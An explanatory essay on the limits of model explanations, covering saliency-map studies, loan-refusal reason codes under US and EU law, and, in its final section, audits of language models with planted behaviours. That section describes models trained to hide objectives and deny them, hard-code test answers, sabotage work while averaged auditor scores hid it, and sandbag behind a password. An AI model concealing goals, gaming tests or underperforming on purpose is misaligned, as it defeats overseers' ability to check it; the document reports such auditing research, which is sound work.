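In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training, so it had learned to rely on the background. Saliency maps correctly emphasised the backgrounds.

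The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model. Across the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for sound models, 2, 2 and 3 for models that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrongly labelled pictures. Most testers noticed that the maps for models that relied on backgrounds highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended those models anyway. Testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The maps would have helped little with that fault, since they looked much the same whether a training picture had the right label or the wrong one.

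An odd background is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case of a shortcut the user doesn't suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures. In one set, for example, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. They called a model faulty only if adding the artefact to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class it had been paired with, and sound only if it moved fewer than 10%.

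The team then measured how similar pairs of saliency maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | The method exposes a known fault |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | The method gives no warning of an unknown fault |
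| Sound model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | The method raises a false alarm |

Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag when the model relied on it, but it also highlighted the tag more than the other methods did when the model ignored it. With the other three methods, the maps of untagged images differed between the faulty and sound models. This difference helps only a developer who has a sound copy of the model for comparison, and that developer would use the sound copy instead. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

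*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. However, it scores the explanations themselves, so it doesn't show whether a person would notice the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Both groups rated dog-breed models on a scale from 1 to 5.

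| Explanation shown | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed people gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made them somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound model. Only informed people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model, and concept scores require someone to name the suspicious concept in advance. The medians are a crude measure, since informed people without an explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one. Still, the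 results fit the team's conclusion that these tools can confirm a visible shortcut someone already suspects but are poor at revealing one that nobody suspects.

### Data scientists who explained the faults away

Some participants in those studies were not professionals. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each person examined a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model with its graphs, and five used SHAP with a model built from decision trees.

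The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants identified 2.5 of them on average. That average overstates their skill with the tools. Ten people doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that they could not improve a model by studying 20 errors, but neither conclusion required much of that skill. The other four problems were faults planted in the data, such as duplicate job categories. Participants detected these in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers asked about the affected features and counted any expression of confusion as a detection.

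For one of these faults, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the graph. Seven of the 11 participants did not question it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues found similar results when they surveyed 197 data scientists. They showed some participants altered explanations that presented the least important features as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as participants who saw genuine explanations did. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. At most 6% could accurately say what the scores on any chart represented. Participants with more machine learning experience gave lower deployment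 ratings.

The survey had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the tools made judgements worse. It does suggest that a developer's approval of a model after viewing SHAP charts is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### Readable models or explanations after the fact

Kaur and colleagues cite Rudin, who argues against using after-the-fact explanations for models in high-stakes settings because they may not faithfully represent what the model does. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and an auditor who sees only the explanation cannot tell where. For example, the maps highlighted a tag that the model ignored. An additive model avoids this problem because its graphs show exactly how it computes its predictions.

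A common reply is that readable models are less accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
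| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |

GA2M was the most accurate on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table includes no neural networks, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with GA2M. There is no sign here that making a model readable reduces its accuracy, at least for tables of named medical measurements.

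Images are a harder case for Rudin's position. A single pixel has no stable meaning, so a doctor could learn nothing from a curve for each pixel. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tried logistic regression on X-rays, they had to use 1,024 features computed by a neural network as inputs. The regression's weights were therefore no easier to interpret, and it did no better at outside hospitals.

A readable model can also be too large to check in full. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examined the top six for each of three patients rather than the whole model. A fault in a rarely used term could easily go unread. Making a model readable also doesn't guarantee that people will check it carefully. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's, but they were no less willing to deploy the model.

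For a risk score based on a few dozen measurements, the evidence favours Rudin's argument for using interpretable models. Developers lose little or no accuracy, and they can correct one term without changing the others. For X-rays and skin photographs, they need after-the-fact explanations to find possible faults, and experiments to check whether those faults are real.

### Measuring the value of an audit

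Adebayo's and Kaur's teams measured ratings and detections, but a hospital would also want to know how much work the tools take and whether the repaired model is better. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) proposes testing explanations on practical tasks such as debugging. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for a shared collection of misleading datasets and deliberately faulty models, but warns that results may not transfer to real work.

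Suppose two equally skilled teams each audit the same 20 models, 10 of which have a planted fault. The numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary tests | Ordinary tests and a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sound models wrongly flagged, out of 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Hours of work | 40 | 60 |
| Faults found per hour | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With the tool, the team finds fewer faults per hour but two more in total, each taking ten extra hours. That time is well spent if either faulty model would have reached thousands of patients. The false alarms are a bigger worry, because most models may not have a serious fault. If only 5 in 100 did, the team would flag about 42 models, of which four would be faulty. The team would need a quick follow-up test, such as swapping the letters on an X-ray, to clear the others.

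After repairing a model, a team also has to choose the right data to measure its performance. The original test set contains the same shortcut as the training data, so a successful repair may lower the model's score on it. Images from other hospitals, or images with the suspicious cue edited out, give a fairer result.

The ordinary tests should include subgroup testing, in which developers calculate a model's errors separately for groups such as women, people over 80 or patients with asthma. This could reveal the X-ray shortcut if someone thought to group the images by source. It would not reveal the asthma fault, because the model's low risk scores for asthma patients match their recorded deaths. A doctor recognises that fault by comparing the graph with medical knowledge. But a doctor might also have noticed the problem before anyone trained a model, from a table of death rates for patients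 with and without asthma. A fair test of readable models would therefore give the comparison team such tables.

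## Explaining a refused loan

A lender that refuses an application may have a legal duty to say why, even if the explanation doesn't improve the lender's decisions. The applicant needs the explanation, which she can use to correct a mistake in her records, contest the refusal, or change something and apply again. US and EU law both entitle her to reasons, but neither guarantees that the reasons will help her do these things.

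### What US lenders must say

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. If it refuses credit, it must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not specific enough.

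The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see how it relates to repayment. The rule doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

However, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may list "length of residence" on the notice without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time, or how much longer would have been enough.

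The reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage that led to it. If an application passes the scoring model and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must be the officer's, not the model's most important features. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses after a further review, the reasons must come from both stages. A separate law also requires lenders that buy a credit score from another company to disclose the key factors behind that score, but those factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal.

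In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars that applied these rules to newer models. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the first confirmed that lenders still had to give specific reasons when they used complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision. The second warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form if it was not the real reason.

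The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the withdrawal notice, quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the CFPB called the decision "not necessarily final" and promised a further review. The withdrawal removed two explicit statements about complex models but did not change Regulation B or the official interpretation. These make no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a lender still has to state its model's reasons for refusing a loan even if it cannot identify them.

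### From feature attributions to reason codes

Lenders usually explain a refusal with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "credit card debt too high". A lender that uses a complex model can produce these codes from feature attributions. It calculates how much each feature lowered the applicant's score compared with a reference group, ranks the features, and translates the top ones into phrases.

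A lender has to make several choices when explaining a refusal, including whether to group related features. Suppose five features describing card use each lower an applicant's score by 8 points, and her short credit history lowers it by 20. Credit history comes first if the lender ranks each feature separately, but card use comes first, with 40 points, if the lender groups those five features under one phrase.

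The choice of reference group matters even when the model is simple. In the following invented example, a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600:

score = 650 − 20 × card debt + 10 × savings + 10 × years of credit history

Debt and savings are in thousands of dollars. An applicant with $8,000 of card debt, no savings and seven years of credit history scores 650 − 160 + 0 + 70 = 560, so the lender refuses her.

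The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she scored furthest below that average.

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who barely passed | Her shortfall | Average for all applicants | Her shortfall |
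|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | −160 | −130 | 30 | −120 | 40 |
| Savings | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Credit history | 70 | 60 | none | 90 | 20 |

Debt is the main reason in the first comparison. Savings is the main reason in the second, which also adds credit history. If the score is a sum of separate terms, these shortfalls equal the values SHAP would calculate with each reference group. Both lists are correct, but the first explains why she scored lower than people who barely passed, and the second explains why she scored lower than the typical applicant.

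### When explanation methods disagree

With more complex models, the reasons given for a refusal can also depend on the explanation method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% said they often encountered explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of them about credit, and the methods often disagreed. Many data scientists who were shown conflicting explanations chose between them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method or the explanation that matched their intuition.

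Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both explanations put it in the same position. In the table above, both comparisons have debt and savings in the top two, so feature agreement is 100%, but the order is reversed, so rank agreement is zero. Disagreement can be much greater with real models, as it was between the lists of features in the first fraud experiment.

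This is a problem because the law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Regulation B allows any method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two comparisons, but both comparisons assume that each factor earns its own points. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of debt may depend on income, so there may be no single number of points for debt. If SHAP ranks debt first and LIME ranks income first, the rule's accuracy requirement does not determine which is the principal reason.

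A lender could exploit this by running several methods and reporting the least embarrassing reasons. An auditor could make that harder by requiring the lender to choose its method and reference group in advance and use them for every applicant. Additive models, like the one for pneumonia patients, make it clear how the score was calculated, but as the example shows, people can still dispute which group to compare the applicant with.

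### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, there were clear signs that this information was false. The score and explanation suggested that her credit standing was very good,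 although the automated assessment had found the opposite.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied, in a concise form that she could understand. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Vienna court's expert had instead thought that the company should give her its mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check them against.

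This suggestion comes much closer to useful advice than a US reason code does. In the invented example, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have passed with $2,000 less debt. But the judgment doesn't require the lender to choose data she can change. The expert's list of factors in CK's case included date of birth, address and sex. "You would have passed if you had been ten years older" could clearly explain a score and might help an applicant complain of discrimination, but it would not help her get the loan.

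Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company in this position must show the protected information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. Showing the formula to an authority could also expose false explanations, because the authority can check whether the explanation matches the formula, which an applicant who receives only a summary usually cannot do.

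The right also applies to companies that calculate credit scores for lenders, even when the lender makes the final refusal. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, an earlier judgment treated producing a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness,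 as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when a loan officer makes a real decision with help from a model. The applicant could then learn what part the model played as well as why the loan was refused.

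On the most direct reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the original date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The date is not entirely clear because the European Union amended the Act shortly before then and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. But the amendments did not change Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe says that obligations they do not specifically address keep their original dates.

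But an applicant may struggle to use Article 86 before December 2027. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no credit model is legally high-risk, so Article 86 covers none of them. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old model could remain outside Article 86 for years. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

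### The cheapest change that reverses a refusal

Reasons for a refusal don't necessarily tell an applicant what to do next. Researchers call a change that would reverse the decision recourse. If x is her current set of features and x′ the set after a change, the best recourse is the solution to this problem:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ pass mark and x′ being feasible for her

"Feasible" rules out changes she cannot make, such as becoming younger. The cost can be money, time or effort.

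The applicant in the example needs 40 more points, and she can change her debt and her savings. Each $1,000 of debt she pays off adds 20 points, and each $1,000 she saves adds 10. If she pays off an amount d and saves an amount s, again in thousands of dollars, she must satisfy:

20d + 10s ≥ 40

If paying off a dollar of debt is as hard for her as saving one, she should pay off debt, because it earns more points per dollar. Paying off $2,000 is enough to reach 600, while she would need to save $4,000 to get the same result. Paying off $1,000 and saving $2,000 would also work, for a total of $3,000. She could also reach 600 by waiting four years for a longer credit history.

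A US notice would not include any of these amounts. If the lender compared her with all applicants, the notice would list savings first. She might then save $2,000, apply again and be refused with 580 points, even though using that money to pay down her debt would have got her the loan.

The answer depends on how hard she finds each option and how much money she can spare, which the lender may not know. She keeps the money she saves, so she may find saving much less of a sacrifice than paying a card company. If saving a dollar is less than half the sacrifice of paying one off, saving $4,000 becomes the easier option. And if she can spare only $1,500 before she needs the loan, she can reach no more than 590 points and has no recourse in time. A lender that doesn't know which option she would find easiest could give her several, with amounts, and let her choose.

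### Two ways the advice can fail

Following the advice takes time, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the applicant spends four months paying off $2,000, which would bring her to 600 points under the old model. The new model gives 8 points for each year of credit history instead of 10 and is otherwise the same. Her score is now 650 − 120 + 0 + 56 = 586, and the lender refuses her again even though she followed its advice.

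She could protect herself by paying off $3,000, which would give her 606 points under the new model. But following the advice would then cost her 50% more, and she cannot know in advance how large a margin she needs. The lender could instead promise to judge her by the old model for, say, six months. Regulation B doesn't require any promise like this. Even when a lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, the CFPB's interpretation sets no minimum period for keeping it open.

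The second problem is that a change can raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay. She could borrow $4,000 from her brother, keep it in her savings account until the lender approves the loan, and then give it back. Her score would rise to 600, but her finances would be no better.

The advice can fail in this way even if nobody tries to cheat. Past borrowers with savings may have repaid more often because they had steady jobs, and their savings were only a sign of this. Saving $4,000 to get approved does not give an applicant a steady job. Paying off card debt is more likely to help her repay, since it lowers her monthly payments.

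Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8% of borrowers with 560 points default and 5% of those with 600 do. If 1,000 refused applicants raise their scores to 600 without becoming more likely to repay, the lender will expect 50 defaults and get 80. When the lender retrains its model on these loans, savings will probably count for less in the score, and the advice will be out of date for honest applicants who are still saving.

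### Compliance and results

A notice can comply fully with the law and still do little to help applicants correct errors, overturn refusals, or get later loans and repay them. A regulator can check compliance on the day the lender sends the notice, but these outcomes become clear only later.

If a clerk typed an income of $3,000 instead of $30,000, a notice that gives "income" as a reason won't reveal the mistake, because Regulation B does not require the notice to state the figure the lender used. A reason such as "delinquent credit obligations" is more helpful for spotting errors, since someone who has never missed a payment will know that something is wrong. In the EU, people have a separate right to see their data, and in its judgment the CJEU relied on that right, rather than the right to an explanation, for checking that the data are correct.

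In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five had an error corrected after disputing it, and for about one in twenty the correction raised their credit score enough to put them in a lower-risk group. But the study does not show how many people find such errors because of a refusal notice. Its participants had expert help and their whole reports, while a refused applicant typically has up to four short phrases explaining the decision.

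Appeals are harder to assess. The US notice rules entitle applicants to reasons but not to a second decision. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene, and the CJEU regards helping them do so as the main purpose of the explanation. CK's case is discouraging, because few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as she did. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself adequately, and more than five years later the CJEU was still clarifying what explanation the company owed her. Even then, the national court had to settle the dispute, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

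BEUC argues that consumers need explanations to detect errors and discrimination and to seek redress, and it wants EU guidelines that link the right to an explanation with the right to complain. The argument is reasonable, but BEUC gives no figures on how often people who receive explanations do these things. Neither the CJEU's judgment nor the CFPB's interpretation gives such figures, or any evidence on whether applicants who received reasons later got loans or repaid them. A claim that explanations improve applicants' finances would need such evidence, but the legal case for explanations does not, since people may be owed reasons whether or not they act on them.

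A lender could test that claim by sending every refused applicant the notice the law requires. It would also tell a randomly chosen half of them the easiest change that would have got them approved, with amounts. It should then count successful disputes, appeals and later approvals among everyone it refused, because people who reapply are probably more determined or better off than those who give up.

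Later approvals alone could be misleading, because borrowing from a brother would count as a success. The lender should also compare repayment by applicants who followed the advice with repayment by other borrowers with the same score. In the example above, a default rate near 5% would suggest that the advice had made people better able to repay, and a rate near 8% would suggest that it had only raised their scores. Some refusals are also correct. An applicant who learns that she cannot afford the loan may benefit most by not applying again, and none of these four measures would record that benefit.

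## Searching language models for planted behaviours

A regulator who doubts a lender's stated reasons can check them against the lender's formula, but someone auditing a language model has no such reference. The model might flatter its users, favour one country in policy discussions or cheat on programming tasks, and nobody can give the auditor a complete list of its faults. If she finds nothing wrong, she can't tell whether the model has no faults or her tools missed them.

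Researchers deal with this as they did with image classifiers, by planting a known fault and asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it. They call the altered language models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 of them to compare auditing tools. Tools that read or alter a model's activations helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit and slightly lowered success with harder ones. Better ways of questioning a model helped much more.

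### A hidden objective and four teams

An earlier auditing game used human investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective called reward-model sycophancy and trained it to conceal the objective. A reward model is a program that imitates human ratings and scores a language model's outputs during training. It makes systematic errors, so a language model can learn to write whatever the reward model overrates, even if users dislike it.

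Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques the teams used. But four teams are too few to show what any one tool contributed, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

Researchers can run AI agents on the same game as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports on an agent that played it with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

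Anthropic names interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning as key to winning. This doesn't show how much sparse autoencoders add for an auditor who can already search the data. If the training data describes the planted behaviour outright, the auditor may not need to read activations. To measure how much sparse autoencoders add, researchers would have to compare investigators who have both tools with investigators who have only the search. Outside auditors usually can't see a company's training data, so they would want to know how much sparse autoencoders add to chat alone.

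### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

AuditBench took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. One type of model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

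Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed the behaviour.

Many models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post about the benchmark that models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so for about 51%. A model that was concealing something would presumably not be so open, so the researchers trained all of them not to confess. Half of the models learned by imitating evasive replies. The other half were also shown confessions marked as replies to avoid, which worked better and cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training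 against confession, the benchmark has 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times with each combination of target model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

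The test was generous because it allowed the agent ten guesses. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour and faced no penalty for wrong guesses, so the success rates measure how often it found a behaviour but not how often it would report one in a model that had none.

### Which tools helped

The three best tools took the model out of its usual role as an assistant, for instance by having it continue plain text. A helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent could suggest a theme for them. The agent then read the results.

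| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing replies from a supplied opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
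| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The benchmark included five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a model's intermediate layers into likely next words. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
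|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Roughly flat, at about 34% |
| Documents | Confessions marked as bad | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Confessions marked as bad | 3.8 points lower |

These gains and losses almost cancel out across the four groups, but the tools differed widely. Steering towards honesty was much worse than having no tool, both overall and in the easiest group, where it lowered the agent's success rate by 11 points. Judging from the published averages, the other four white-box tools raised success by about 11 points in that group and about 3 points overall. Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from sparse autoencoders or the logit lens, so most of the gain came from activation oracles and from steering in a direction associated with confessing.

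A single behaviour can also strongly affect these averages. In the easiest group, one model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight by showing features about AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. The oracles' gain on this behaviour adds almost six points to their average over the 14 behaviours in the group, so a different choice of behaviours could have noticeably changed the result.

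The best black-box tool, text continuation with a helper model, also has a weakness. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations, since all four groups are the same size. A model that has just been trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when it continues a text, but if the behaviour arose in some other way, there might be no such documents to reproduce. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

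The comparison also gave the best black-box tools an advantage. The agent could tell the helper model what to look for, but the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts. An agent investigating a possible bias about regulation could not check which features were active in a conversation about regulation. White-box tools that allowed such checks might do better.

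### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the tool's outputs pointed towards it. Tools that did well in such tests often did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

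Agents often underused a good tool. When they could have the model continue plain text but had to write the prompts themselves, they did not try this in two-thirds of runs. They found only about 15% of the document-trained behaviours that the same technique reliably exposed with a helper model. They also tended to use tools too cautiously, for example by supplying an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

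Some tools produced so many false leads that the agent did worse than without them. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real one. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without the tool, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri found the model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with chat alone.

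An agent can see a relevant clue and still miss the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is an obvious clue to anyone who already knows about the cheating. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. A judge who knows the behaviour only has to recognise a clue, while an investigator has to pick one hypothesis out of thousands. Tests of a tool's output alone will therefore tend to overestimate its practical value.

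Black-box audits can lose evidence in the same way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on models before release. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this, because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. This was an easy test, because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

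### Models that underperform on purpose

A company might judge a model safe to release because it fails tests of dangerous skills. That judgement would be wrong if the model had the skills but was hiding them, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which investigators had to distinguish models that were sandbagging from models that were not.

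One team prepared five models. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tests unless a password appeared in its instructions, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, but the team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to question the models and apply probes, then another 80 in which it could also train them. The table shows how likely the second team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

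| Model | Truth | After questioning and probes | After training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by classifying every model as not sandbagging. The scoring rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the investigators were at least 90% confident, which probably led them to exaggerate their estimates. However, their report did recommend Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

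Probes were arguably the most successful method in the first phase. The investigators had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to be honest from those when it was told to be dishonest, and was following those instructions. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The scores for Cedar changed no decision, so they were not actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense.

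Their distrust was understandable. Baobab's double negatives also set off its probe, and the investigators had no clean way to correct for this. Maple scored too high because they compared it with too small and narrow a sample of ordinary conversations. On Oak, they checked the probe by telling the model to underperform. The scores did not rise as they should have, so the investigators rightly ignored the probe. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators might have trusted the reading on Cedar more if they had looked more closely at which words set off the probes.

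Training a model on one correct answer worked better. It restored Cedar's full performance and changed the investigators' minds about that model. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tests, where the researchers later found that it raised accuracy by about 35 points. But it also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so a jump in performance doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. Developers may not need to know why a model was failing if they only need to know what it can do.

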